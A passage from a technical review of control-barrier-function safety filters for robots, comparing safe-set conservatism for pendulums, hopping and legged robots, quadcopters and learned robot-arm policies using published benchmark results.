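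A natural hand-written rule caps the pendulum's outward speed at $\alpha$ times the angle left before the limit. The table compares this rule with other safe sets by the highest speed each allows when the pendulum is upright. An energy calculation gives the rows for the largest possible sets.

| Safe set | Highest speed when upright |
|---|---|
| Simple rule, $\alpha = 4$ per second | 4.2 rad/s |
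| Largest possible, no push | 3.3 rad/s |
| Largest possible, with the push | 3.0 rad/s |
| Simple rule, $\alpha = 2$ per second | 2.1 rad/s |
| Barrier derived from full braking | 1.0 rad/s |
| Ellipse from the 2023 paper | 0.5 rad/s |

The first rule is invalid, because a pendulum that passes upright at 4.2 rad/s will reach 60 degrees whatever the motor does. The rules below the third row are safe, but their sets are too small. Oh and colleagues derived the fifth set, which is so small because the derivation uses the 0.84 rad/s² of braking available at 60 degrees for every angle. A motor with this limit can hold the pendulum inside the ellipse from every point, so the ellipse's only fault is its size. Oh and colleagues call it invalid because Alan and colleagues wrote it without a motor limit.

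The unknown push reduces the highest speed by 0.3 rad/s, and the barrier derived from full braking reduces it by another 2.0 rad/s. Most of the conservatism in this example therefore comes from the formula for $h$, and better knowledge of the push would hardly reduce it.

### The largest safe set and its price

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes the largest safe set directly. It treats control as a game in which the controller tries to keep the clearance $g(x)$ positive and the disturbance tries to make it negative. The value $V(x)$ of a state is the smallest clearance the controller can guarantee from there on:

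$$V(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\; \max_u \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f(x,u,d)$ is the next state after command $u$ and disturbance $d$. A computer starts with $V = g$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After $k$ passes, $V$ is the clearance that the controller can guarantee over $k$ steps. Once $V$ stops changing, the states where it is zero or positive form the largest safe set. If a filter allows any state outside this set, some disturbance in the assumed range can lead to failure. Oh and colleagues also prove that $V$ is a valid robust barrier function in discrete time.

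The computer has to store and update $V$ on a grid that covers all the state variables. With 100 values per variable, the pendulum needs 10,000 grid points, a machine with four state variables needs 100 million, and the hopper needs $10^{32}$. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) reports that grid solvers are limited to fewer than five state variables. The computed $V$ also holds only for one arrangement of obstacles and one disturbance range. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, considers the computation too demanding to repeat whenever a robot sees new surroundings, and trains neural networks on solutions computed beforehand. One of his methods replaces the grid with a search over extreme motor commands to produce barrier candidates for machines with up to 13 state variables.

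### What the hopper's filter predicts

Compton and colleagues leave the barrier on the simplified model and add a buffer that depends on the full state of the robot:

$$L_f h(z) + L_g h(z)\,v \;\ge\; -\alpha h(z) + \delta(x)$$

Here $z$ is the robot's position in the simplified model, $v$ is the commanded velocity and $x$ is the full state. The buffer $\delta(x)$ is the smallest value for which the full robot, simulated forward from $x$, satisfies the barrier condition along the whole predicted path. To find it, a program starts with $\delta = 0$, simulates the robot for a short time and records the worst shortfall in the condition. It then raises $\delta$ in proportion to the shortfall and simulates again. If the simulated robot satisfies the condition with a margin, the program lowers $\delta$.

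For the lagging wall robot, a constant buffer of 0.07 m/s is just enough to prevent the collision, but the robot settles 7 cm from the wall. Because the system is linear, the required buffer scales in proportion to the robot's distance and speed, so a predicted buffer shrinks as the robot comes to rest.

The repeated simulations are slow, so Compton and colleagues train a neural network to output $\delta$. They simulate many hoppers in parallel, compute a target for $\delta$ at every state visited, fit the network and repeat the process with the new buffer. The training penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate of the same size. For example, with a weight of 0.9 on underestimates and 0.1 on overestimates, the best possible network outputs a buffer large enough in 90 percent of the simulated cases at each state.

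The cases differ because the simulations randomise the position of the hopper's centre of mass. Compton and colleagues chose to vary this position because the hopper is very sensitive to it and nobody knows its exact value on the real robot. A wider range of positions produces larger shortfalls, so the network learns a larger buffer. The range therefore plays the same role as the disturbance bound in a worst-case filter.

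Conservatism was measured only in simple simulations. In one, a point mass with lagging velocity control had to pass several obstacles. Without a buffer, the filter let it violate the safety constraint. The filter kept the mass safe both when it computed the buffer $\delta$ by repeated simulation and when it used a learned $\delta$, and the paths were almost identical. The simulation-based version uses the exact dynamics of the simulated mass, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for an oracle, so learning added little caution here. In a one-dimensional test, the learned filter was slightly conservative near the edge of the safe set. No buffer helps beyond the edge, so the required buffer jumps to infinity there, and the network can only approximate the jump with a slope. Because training also capped the targets at 5, the filter still returns a command beyond the edge, where none is safe.

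In hardware tests, ARCHER hopped through a cluttered area towards a goal. It violated the safety constraint several times without a buffer but stayed safe with both versions of $\delta$. The version with repeated simulation updated only about 5 times a second, too slowly to follow a single hop, while the learned version updated 100 times a second. The learned version's buffer grew while the robot was in the air, where it cannot change its velocity, and dropped sharply at each landing. A constant buffer would always have to be as large as the one in flight. The published comparison shows one run per filter and gives no travel times, so we don't know how much the buffer slowed the robot.

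### A quadcopter with a simulated way out

Knoedler and colleagues build the barrier function during flight. As in the method from the first section, its value is the smallest clearance along an evasive manoeuvre, but a computer simulates the manoeuvre instead of evaluating a formula. A fallback policy, such as braking, generates the manoeuvre. Simulation also works for machines whose equations nobody can solve by hand.

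This barrier satisfies the CBF condition because the fallback policy always provides an allowed command that keeps the barrier from falling, even when the motors are weak. As the machine follows the policy, the path ahead is the rest of the path already checked, so its smallest clearance cannot be lower. Any fallback policy works, but a poor one gives a small safe set. If the fallback only brakes, for example, the filter excludes states from which the machine could have swerved to safety. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids this loss by choosing the best command at every step.

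The computer can simulate only a limited time ahead. For a simulated Segway without disturbances, a horizon of 5 seconds was too short, and the filter allowed states that later led to failure. With 10 seconds, the safe region looked the same as with 30. Gacsi and colleagues' backup-controller method requires the simulated path to end in a small region known to be safe. Knoedler and colleagues drop that requirement, so a short horizon makes their filter too permissive instead of too cautious.

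The filter also needs the barrier's gradient, which the simulation's time steps distort. A vehicle moving at 0.7 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² stops after 0.7 seconds, and at that speed its stopping distance grows by 0.7 m per m/s of speed. A simulation with 0.5-second steps places the furthest point at 0.5 seconds and gives a rate of 0.5 m per m/s. Knoedler and colleagues draw a smooth curve through the simulated points and use its extreme value, which removes the error in this example.

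The robust version of the filter simulates the fallback policy under several random disturbance sequences (64 in the quadcopter tests) and keeps the worst result. The samples include many extreme values because the worst disturbance often lies at the edge of the allowed range. Still, the worst of 64 samples can be milder than the true worst case. If a quadcopter is heavier than its model, for example, the error always points the same way, and the random sequences may not include a disturbance that persistent.

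The quadcopter was a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone. The filter modeled it as a point that accelerates as commanded, but the real drone received position targets and followed them with its own onboard controller. Knoedler and colleagues treated the whole mismatch between the two as an unknown acceleration. They generated six random flight paths and placed a round obstacle where each path was densest. At $\alpha = 5$, the drone collided on all six paths when the filter ignored disturbances and on none when it used the worst of the 64 samples. The filter looked 5 seconds ahead and ran 100 times a second on a laptop.

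They then varied the decay rate $\alpha$. The filter without disturbances avoided collisions only when $\alpha$ was small enough, while the robust one avoided them at every value tested. Without a robust margin, a small $\alpha$ thus has to provide the margin, and a designer can only find a small enough value by trial. With the robust filter, the designer can choose $\alpha$ for smooth or quick flight without risking a collision, at least within the tested range. The hardware results give the smallest distance to the obstacle, which shows safety but not how far the filter pushed the drone off its path.

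### Why the quadruped would not jump

For a quadruped with 36 state variables, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, approximate the reachability game with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error in a simulator. One neural network chooses motor commands to preserve clearance, and another chooses pushes to destroy it. A third network learns $Q(x,u,d)$, the smallest clearance that will follow if the robot takes command $u$ and receives push $d$. The filter then selects the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

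$$\min_d Q(x,u,d) \;\ge\; \beta\big(V(x)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much of the present value the robot may give up in one step. The filter needs no equations of motion while it runs.

The same group had already used this condition in the pendulum paper to keep a simulated Go2 from falling under pushes of up to 50 N. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials, compared with 16 percent without a filter and 38 percent with a filter that switched from the walking policy to a learned fallback only at the last moment. Oh and colleagues explain that the learned values are slightly wrong and a last-minute correction leaves no margin for that error.

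In the gap study, the Go2 must jump across a 25 cm gap, land and stay upright on the far side. The robot fails if its trunk comes too close to the ground, if it tilts too far or if any part other than a foot hits something too hard. Its nominal controller only walks towards the far side, so the jump has to come from the filter's corrections. In simulation, a learned adversary pushes the torso with up to 30 N at any point and in any direction. Oh and colleagues compared three filters over 1,000 simulated episodes each.

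| What the filter preserves | Stayed safe | Reached the far side | Reached it and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Avoiding failure until the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reaching the far side and staying safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The avoid-only filter almost never let the robot cross because its value measures only the danger of failure, not whether the robot reaches the far side. Standing still on the near side scores well, and jumping scores worse because a push in mid-air could make the robot land badly. So whenever the walking policy takes the robot towards the edge, the filter steers it back to what is safe at that moment. In the example Oh and colleagues show, the robot ends up with its hind legs still on the starting side.

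The third filter uses a value that is positive only in states from which the robot can still cross and stay safe, whatever the adversary does. A robot that approaches the edge slowly may have too little speed to jump, so the filter has to correct the commands earlier. In the hardware run, the robot builds up momentum, crouches and takes off.

With exact values, the avoid-only filter would allow at least as many states as the third one, because a robot can stay safe from any state where it can cross safely. It is the least conservative of the three by the size of its safe set, yet it blocks the task almost completely. The third filter excludes some safe states, such as those too close to the edge for a run-up, and its safe rate does not differ significantly from that of the avoid-only filter.

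A smaller disturbance bound would probably not have helped the avoid-only filter. Oh and colleagues repeated the comparison without any disturbance, in simulated races between model cars. The car with the avoid-only filter stayed stuck behind a slower opponent and averaged 1.0 overtakes per race. With the third filter, it averaged 9.6. About 98 percent of races were collision-free with either filter.

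The second filter uses a value that stops at the first touch of the far side. With this filter, the robot crossed in 87.4 percent of episodes, but in 24 percent of all episodes it crossed and then failed. With the third filter, the robot crossed successfully in every episode in which it stayed safe, and it failed before reaching the far side in about 10 percent of episodes. In theory, a robot that starts in a winnable state stays safe against every permitted push, but this guarantee requires exact values, and the networks only approximate them. The real Go2 crossed and landed safely with the third filter, but the paper reports no success rate for hardware.

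### The simulated range as a margin

Each of these filters depends on a range an engineer chose in the simulator for the position of the hopper's centre of mass, the quadcopter's unknown acceleration or the force on the quadruped's torso. The range determines which states and commands the filter allows. Doubling the push assumed in the pendulum's filter lowers the pendulum's highest safe speed when upright from 3.0 to 2.7 rad/s. At a push of about 2.7 rad/s², the motor can no longer hold the pendulum at 60 degrees, so the safe set has to end before that angle.

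Robot engineers mostly use domain randomization, which randomly varies the simulator, to train walking policies without a filter. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measures how the width of the ranges affects such a policy. It compares three sets of ranges for masses, friction, motor strength and delay on TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid. Link masses varied by ±20 percent in the narrow set, ±40 in the reference set and ±60 in the wide set. On a simulated robot with nominal parameters, the average error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s after training with the narrow ranges, 0.20 with the reference ranges and 0.27 with the wide ones. The paper attributes the larger error with the wide ranges than with the reference ranges to conservative behaviour. The narrow policy probably did worst because its ranges did not cover the difference between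 the training and test simulators. The ranges hardly affected the errors in sideways speed and turning.

A range also protects only against the errors that engineers included in it. When the test widened all ranges by 10 percent and varied the ground friction further, the reference policy's success rate fell from 94.1 to 89.5 percent. The real robot, with modified feet and extra batteries, fell with every version of that policy on a soft gym mat, which training had not included.

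Unlike a worst-case bound, a randomization range can also cover the wrong values. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes a legged robot that holds its body too high and tips over when trained with payloads heavier than the real one. If the training payloads are too light, the robot crouches too close to the ground, and if the training friction is too high, it relies on grip that the real floor does not provide.

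The size of the margin also depends on the training method. Standard domain randomization limits the average cost of unsafe behaviour over all simulated robots. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which the resulting policy breaks its limit on the real robot even though every simulated robot is arbitrarily close to the real one. Compton and colleagues' network covers a chosen share of the simulated cases, Knoedler and colleagues take the worst of a sample, and the quadruped's adversary searches for the worst push it can find. Given the same range, these methods would produce increasingly cautious filters, in that order.

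*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot's important properties first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. For the hopper, this would mean weighing and balancing the robot to narrow the range for its centre of mass. The quadruped's range is harder to narrow because Oh and colleagues use the 30 N push partly to cover the difference between simulator and hardware, and the push does not correspond to any single measurable quantity. A push on the torso also cannot fully imitate a foot that slips at take-off. The successful jump on hardware shows that 30 N was enough for that floor, but a smaller bound might also have worked.

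## Robot arms driven by learned policies, with a filter on the output

Most nominal controllers in the earlier sections can continue from whatever state a filter leaves the machine in. For example, a cruise controller keeps steering the gap toward its target distance after the filter slows the car. But a robot arm that learned its task from human demonstrations imitates what people did in similar situations, so its behaviour is hard to predict when the filter leaves it in an unfamiliar one.

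Many of these arms run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motions. Two studies from the end of 2025 added a CBF filter to learned policies, with opposite effects on task completion. In one, the filter raised the share of completed tasks from 51 to 68 percent. In the other, an arm completed its task in 77 percent of trials with no filter, 43 percent with a CBF filter and 80 percent with a filter that only slows the arm down.

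### From a camera image to an ellipsoid

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, the filter that raised success. AEGIS works with an existing VLA without retraining, and the tests used π0.5 from Physical Intelligence. The VLA commands a gripper velocity 20 times a second, and AEGIS replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the CBF condition. The function $h$ is the distance between two ellipsoids, one around the gripper and one around an obstacle. With a decay rate of 10 per second, the filter starts to limit an approach at 0.2 m/s only when the ellipsoids are 2 cm apart. The condition has no robust margin, so the only allowance for error is that the ellipsoids are larger than the objects they enclose.

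To find the obstacle, AEGIS gives the instruction and a camera image to a vision-language model, which identifies the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. An object detector draws a box around that object, and two depth cameras convert the region into 3D points. AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster of the rest and computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains it.

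The smallest ellipsoid around a carton 7 cm wide, 7 cm deep and 20 cm tall has 2.7 times the carton's volume and reaches 7.3 cm above its top, so an arm passing over the carton has to rise about 7 cm higher than necessary. Hu and colleagues report that the filter can drive the arm to heights that are rare in the training data, and that the policy may then behave erratically and fail to get back to its target.

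The gripper's orientation matters when the target is close to the obstacle. The gripper's ellipsoid has semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm. At the height of the carton's centre, the gripper's centre must stay 12 cm from the carton's centre if the gripper's narrow side faces the carton, and 18 cm if its wide side does. The arm can therefore grasp a bowl 15 cm from the carton's centre only if the gripper's narrow side is turned far enough toward the carton.

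AEGIS's ellipsoid can also be too small to enclose the obstacle, because AEGIS discards points and the cameras may miss some surfaces. The safety proof assumes that the ellipsoid encloses the obstacle and that the vision-language model identified the right obstacle. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions. Others happen because the filter protects only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can still hit something.

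### Why the filter raised task success

Hu and colleagues built the SafeLIBERO benchmark from LIBERO, an existing set of simulated tasks, by adding household objects as obstacles to 16 tasks. The obstacle stands near the target in Level I and in the arm's path in Level II. Each of the 32 scenarios has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600 across four suites, one of which consists of long tasks with several steps.

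In the first version of *VLSA*, where the arm could move its gripper but not turn it, AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 18.69 to 77.85 percent and task success from 50.88 to 68.13 percent. The project page still shows these figures, but the latest version of the paper adds tests in which the gripper can also turn.

| Gripper motion | Filter | Episodes without collision | Task success | Success on long tasks |
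|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | None | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Translation only | AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| Translation and rotation | None | 17.1% | 57.8% | 54.3% |
| Translation and rotation | AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% | 46.3% |

The latest abstract reports gains of more than 50 percent in avoidance and nearly 10 percent in success, both of which are percentage points (51.8 and 9.7). The gain in success is smaller than in the first version mainly because the unfiltered arm does better when it can turn its gripper, while the filtered arm completes about as many tasks either way.

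SafeLIBERO does not end an episode when the arm hits something, but a collision still often ruins the task because the arm knocks over an obstacle that then covers or blocks the target. The gain in success from avoiding collisions is concentrated in a few scenarios. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists the translation-only results for each scenario. AEGIS raised success from 6 to 92 percent in one Level I scenario and from 0 to 74 percent in another, and these two of the 32 scenarios account for 29 percent of the overall gain.

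On the long tasks with rotation, AEGIS lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points. Without the filter, the arm hit something in more than four fifths of those episodes but still finished over half of them. A filter's net effect on success therefore depends on how much damage the collisions would have done. On a benchmark with heavy, stable obstacles, AEGIS would have prevented fewer failures, and its detours could have made its overall effect negative.

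Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a real arm, on tasks such as putting a cup in a bowl. They show those runs on video but do not report success rates.

### Steering around or slowing down

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. Its nominal controllers are mostly diffusion policies, networks that produce a short sequence of motions by starting with a random sequence and removing noise in several steps. People record the demonstrations that train such policies without a safety filter, so the demonstrations contain no examples of how to continue after a filter has pushed the arm aside.

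A CBF filter pushes the arm aside because it removes only the harmful part of a command. Suppose the policy commands 0.2 m/s towards an obstacle and 0.1 m/s sideways, and the CBF condition limits the approach speed to 0.05 m/s. The filter leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the angle between the arm's motion and the line to the obstacle grows from 27 to 63 degrees. A path-consistent filter would divide the whole command by four, so the arm would move at 0.05 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.025 m/s sideways, keeping the commanded direction.

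The difference is larger if the obstacle is a moving hand. As the hand approaches, $h$ falls even while the arm stands still, so near the boundary the CBF condition requires the arm to back away. A robust margin has the same effect, as with the robot that backed away from the wall. The path-consistent filter instead stops the arm where it is.

PACS, a filter by Römer and colleagues, turns each sequence of motions from the policy into a smooth trajectory. Up to 1,000 times a second, it checks a short piece of this trajectory followed by a full stop on the same path. It computes every place that the arm and a nearby person could reach in that time, given limits on the person's speed and on the measurement error. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stop that passed. Where contact is allowed, as when the arm takes a block from someone's hand, it only has to slow until its kinetic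 energy is below an injury threshold.

Slowing the arm could also cause errors in a policy that relies on the arm moving at a certain speed. But on the real arm, the policies receive only images and joint angles, with no explicit velocities, so their inputs are much the same whether the arm moves slowly or quickly.

In the sorting task, a real arm put red blocks in a box while a person took away green ones. Over 30 trials per filter, the arm succeeded in 80 percent with PACS and 43 percent with the CBF filter, so the reported advantage of 37 percent is in percentage points. Across three real tasks and two policies, average success was 80 percent with PACS and 79 percent without a filter, but the unfiltered arm broke the safety rule in every trial.

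In simulation, a sphere moved over the table while the arm did one of three standard tasks. The CBF filter averaged 4 percent success. PACS averaged 69 or 72 percent, depending on whether the safety rule allowed gentle contact, which is 65 to 68 points higher. With the safety check switched off, the same arm reached 70 percent. The 51 percent that Römer and colleagues also quote seems to be an average over simulation and hardware, since it is the mean of 65 and 37.

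A success rate of 4 percent seems too low for distribution shift alone to explain. In two of the tasks, the CBF filter failed in all 100 attempts. The sphere crosses the area where the arm has to work, so if the filter makes the arm retreat, the arm may never be able to grasp. The evidence of distribution shift is better for the real arm. Plots of the gripper's path show the CBF filter often pushing it out of the region that the demonstrations cover, and Römer and colleagues report that the policy had difficulty recovering from there. They do not count how many failures began this way.

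### What slowing cannot do

A path-consistent filter keeps the arm on the policy's planned path, so it cannot get the arm past an object standing on that path. In SafeLIBERO's Level II, it would stop the arm in front of the obstacle until time ran out, avoiding every collision it could predict but failing most of the tasks. The policy might change its plan while the arm waits, but little would prompt it to, since the images barely change. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work.

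PACS also has an uncertainty margin, but it delays the arm instead of reducing the space it can use. The published joint limits imply that a joint moving at 2 rad/s needs about 0.23 s to stop. If a hand moves at 2 m/s, it covers 45 cm in that time. Where no contact is allowed, the arm has to start braking when the hand comes within that distance plus the arm's own stopping distance and the measurement error, even if the hand is only reaching for a green block. The braking did not lower success in the sorting task, because the person soon moved away. A person who works beside the arm all day could keep it almost stationary.

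Stopping also does not protect against every moving object. The safety rule counts contact with a motionless arm as safe, which is reasonable when a person touches it with a hand but less so when a trolley rolls towards it. A CBF filter would at least try to move the arm out of the way.

### A filter that waits until the last moment

An arm can stall for a different reason, even with a filter that never slows it gradually. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A formula for $h$ is hard to write for this task because the danger depends on how the soft bag folds, so the team trained a network on video to predict what happens after each action, and people labelled images as spilled or not. Reinforcement learning then uses the network and labels to produce a value $Q(z,a)$,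 which, as in the quadruped's filter, estimates how safe the arm can remain after action $a$ in situation $z$.

Earlier filters of this kind do not change the policy's actions until the value of its next action drops below a threshold, then hand control to a fallback policy designed only for safety. In the bag task, the fallback keeps the sweets in the bag but does not lift it. When the diffusion policy regains control, it attempts the same unsafe lift again, and the arm stalls.

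A CBF condition corrects the command earlier and by less. The arm takes the action closest to the policy's that satisfies

$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(V(z) - \epsilon\big)$$

where $V(z)$ is the value of the safest action and $\epsilon$ a small allowance for learning errors. Unlike the decay rate elsewhere, this $\alpha$ is the fraction of the present value that must remain after one step, 0.85 or 0.925 in their tests of a fixed lifting motion. The filter draws thousands of candidate actions and checks them all in about 10 ms.

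This fails with the values that earlier methods learn. People give only yes-or-no labels, so the learned measure of danger jumps at the moment of spilling, and every action looks equally safe until just before then. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the value function can change no faster than a constant times the rate of change of this measure, so a value function with useful slopes needs a measure that changes gradually. They learn such a measure from the same labels by penalizing steep slopes during training. In a simulated test, the penalty cut the largest one-step jump from 1.2 to 0.17. They also trained $Q$ on actions from the task policy, because values learned only from the cautious fallback are unreliable for the actions the filter must evaluate.

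On the real arm, each filter had 20 attempts from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Safe but never lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch at the last moment | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF, abrupt danger measure | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switching filter, every run that would have spilled stalled instead, so the success rate did not rise. All three filters prevented every spill, so the 42-point gap in success between them and LatentCBF is entirely lost performance. The gap comes from the shape of the barrier and the timing of the correction. Predicting the bag more accurately would not have closed it as long as the danger measure still changed abruptly.

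LatentCBF had an advantage over AEGIS apart from its filter, because its diffusion policy was trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. The policy had therefore already learned a safe way to lift the bag. From the starting position where the unfiltered policy always spilled, a small push towards the safe grasp was enough for the arm to succeed in all 20 attempts. From the position where the policy varied between grasps, the arm stalled in 60 percent of attempts. Nakamura and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the filter pushing the arm into states outside the policy's training data.

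### Putting the barrier inside the generation step

π0.5 and similar VLAs generate their motions by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. The model starts from a random sequence of ten actions and moves it towards a plausible one in ten small steps. AEGIS corrects the finished result, one action at a time. English and colleagues apply the correction during generation. After each of the ten steps, their program adds up the commanded velocities to predict where the gripper will be after each action, and applies the maze robot's step-by-step barrier condition, without the margin $c$, to each of the ten pairs of neighbouring positions.

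If any of the ten conditions fails, the program finds the smallest change to the whole sequence that satisfies them and continues generating from there. Later generation steps then adjust the rest of the motion to the correction, which should keep the result closer to the motions the model learned. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the barrier lets the clearance shrink by up to 90 percent per action, so by itself it hardly slows the approach. The filter reacts earlier because it looks ten actions ahead, or half a second at 20 actions a second. Early in the generation, though, the sequence is still mostly noise, so some corrections may prevent collisions that the finished motion would not have caused.

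On SafeLIBERO, this guidance reached 82.81 percent collision avoidance and 81.62 percent success, compared with 77.85 and 68.13 percent for AEGIS. On the long tasks, its success rate was 76.75 percent, compared with 43.75 percent for AEGIS. English and colleagues attribute the gap to distribution shift that builds up when an arm passes the same obstacle several times and the filter pushes it away each time.

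Two differences in the set-up make the gap hard to interpret. The AEGIS figures come from Hu and colleagues' published runs, which located obstacles with cameras, while English and colleagues took the positions from the simulator. The time limits also seem to differ. Hu and colleagues stopped episodes at 300 steps, except in the long suite, where the limit was 550. With the new guidance, episodes in one of the shorter scenarios averaged 484 steps, more than the old limit allowed. A longer limit gives a slow or hesitant arm more chances to finish, so part of the 33-point gain on long tasks may be unrelated to distribution shift.

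*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* reports a smaller hardware comparison of more than 150 trials on a small arm, using virtual barriers such as a plane above the table that the gripper must not cross. The test is cleaner because crossing a barrier does no physical harm, so the filter cannot raise task success by preventing accidents. The unfiltered model completed 75 percent of its tasks and stayed safe in 15 percent of trials. With a CBF filter on the output, both figures were 68 percent. With the barrier inside the generation step, the arm completed 77 percent of its tasks and stayed safe in every trial.

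The output filter lowered the success rate by about 7 points, and moving the barrier into the model recovered the loss. With roughly 50 trials per method, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but the difference in safety, 100 against 68 percent, is too large for that.

This method also adds its own margin because it combines the barriers for all the actions in a sequence into one smooth function, a soft minimum. For $n$ barriers and a sharpness $k$, the soft minimum can be lower than the true minimum by up to $\ln(n)/k$. If the barriers are distances, ten of them with $k = 100$ per metre can add up to 2.3 cm of margin. A larger $k$ reduces this margin but makes the correction more abrupt.

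### Deciding what counts as an obstacle

AEGIS treats one object as the obstacle and ignores the rest. If the vision-language model selects the wrong object, the arm can hit the real obstacle. If it selects the object the arm is supposed to pick up, the gripper cannot reach that object at any decay rate.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats everything except the current target as an obstacle. It identifies the target using the VLA's attention heads, each of which computes how strongly one part of the network's input influences another. In π0.5, the attention of one head concentrates on the object the arm is about to approach. Park and colleagues found this head by logging four episodes of one SafeLIBERO suite, then used it for all suites.

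At each step, their filter, KNOWS, adds up this attention for each object over the recent images and divides it by the object's area in the image, so that larger objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter removes it from the list of obstacles. Otherwise, every object in the scene stays on the list, including the target, and the filter blocks the task until the signal becomes clear. If the filter confidently picks the wrong object, it becomes too permissive, because it removes a real obstacle from the list.

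The whole procedure takes 49 ms per step, just under the 50 ms available, so the filter can follow moving objects. Park and colleagues added a Level III to SafeLIBERO in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the episode. They compared KNOWS with a filter that takes one obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start and never updates it. The table averages their results over the four suites.

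| Obstacle | Filter | Task success | Episodes with a collision | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target (I) | None | 55% | 88% | 12% |
| | Fixed obstacle | 73% | 18% | 63% |
| | KNOWS | 68% | 24% | 60% |
| In the path (II) | None | 58% | 77% | 20% |
| | Fixed obstacle | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| | KNOWS | 71% | 31% | 54% |
| Moving (III) | None | 69% | 76% | 21% |
| | Fixed obstacle | 64% | 71% | 26% |
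| | KNOWS | 69% | 27% | 56% |

With a moving obstacle, the fixed filter barely reduces collisions because the obstacle is no longer at the position the filter uses. The filter is also too cautious, since it still keeps the arm out of the space where the obstacle used to be. Average success falls below that of the unfiltered arm.

On average, KNOWS cuts collisions at Level III by 44 points compared with the fixed filter, but it lowers task success in some suites. In the Spatial suite at Level III, task success fell from 86.5 percent without a filter to 66.5 percent with KNOWS. Collision-free success still rose from 14.5 to 54.5 percent, because most of the unfiltered successes involved a collision. In the Long suite at Level II, task success fell from 47 to 35 percent, and the fixed filter did better than KNOWS on every measure.

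Long tasks have several targets in turn, so the attention signal has more opportunities to be wrong. Its quality also depends on how well the policy is performing. Park and colleagues recorded the signal in 80 long episodes without using it for control. In random pairs of one successful and one failed episode, early attention on the correct target was stronger in the successful episode 89 percent of the time. The filter therefore has the least reliable information about the target in episodes where the policy is already performing poorly.

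### Separating the three kinds of loss

An arm may fail to finish its task under a filter because the margin is too large, because the arm ends up in a state its policy was not trained on, or because its target is on the list of obstacles. An oracle filter that also had the true shapes would remove only the margin. It would still push the arm off its demonstrated path whenever the policy headed for an obstacle, and it would still block the target if the target were listed as an obstacle.

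The SafeLIBERO results allow a rough estimate of how much of the lost task success comes from the margin. AEGIS locates its obstacle with cameras, while Park and colleagues' fixed filter gets the location from the simulator. On the two levels with stationary obstacles, the fixed filter had collisions in 21 percent of episodes and completed the task in 70 percent, compared with 31 percent and 67.5 percent for AEGIS with rotation. Better knowledge of the obstacle therefore prevented many collisions but added only about 3 points of success. The estimate is rough because the two filters also use different barrier formulas. Both enclose objects in ellipsoids, so the 3 points don't include the loss from the ellipsoids themselves.

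On the long tasks without moving obstacles, KNOWS completed 42 percent and the fixed filter 54 percent. This is the closest comparison for estimating the effect of misidentified targets, but the 12-point gap probably overstates that effect, since KNOWS also has to avoid many more objects and track them through occlusions. In the other three suites, KNOWS did slightly better on average.

Distribution shift is the hardest loss to measure because it usually starts with one of the others. For example, a taller ellipsoid around the carton makes the arm lift higher, and the policy then fails at a height it has never seen. This looks like a policy failure, but an exact model of the carton might have prevented it. An engineer could test for this in a simulator by saving the state in which the filter leaves the arm, removing the obstacle and the filter, and letting the policy continue. If the arm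 completes the task, the obstacle or the filter was blocking it. If it still fails, the policy can't recover from that state, and neither a smaller margin nor a correct list of obstacles would help from that point.

Hu and colleagues suggest adding training data for the states that filters lead to. Recording demonstrations with the filter running would provide this data, because the demonstrator would have to finish the task from wherever the filter pushed the arm. None of these studies trained a policy on such demonstrations.

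## Language-model planners above a filter they cannot see

A language-model planner outputs a sequence of steps in words, which other programs turn into motion, whereas the vision-language-action models of the previous section output motions directly. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, SAFER. When the planner outputs "Move Robot 1 to table A", a parser looks up the table's position and sets a goal for the robot's wheeled base, 0.6 m from the table's centre. A motion controller computes the velocity that would take the base there, and a CBF filter replaces that velocity if it breaks the safety condition.

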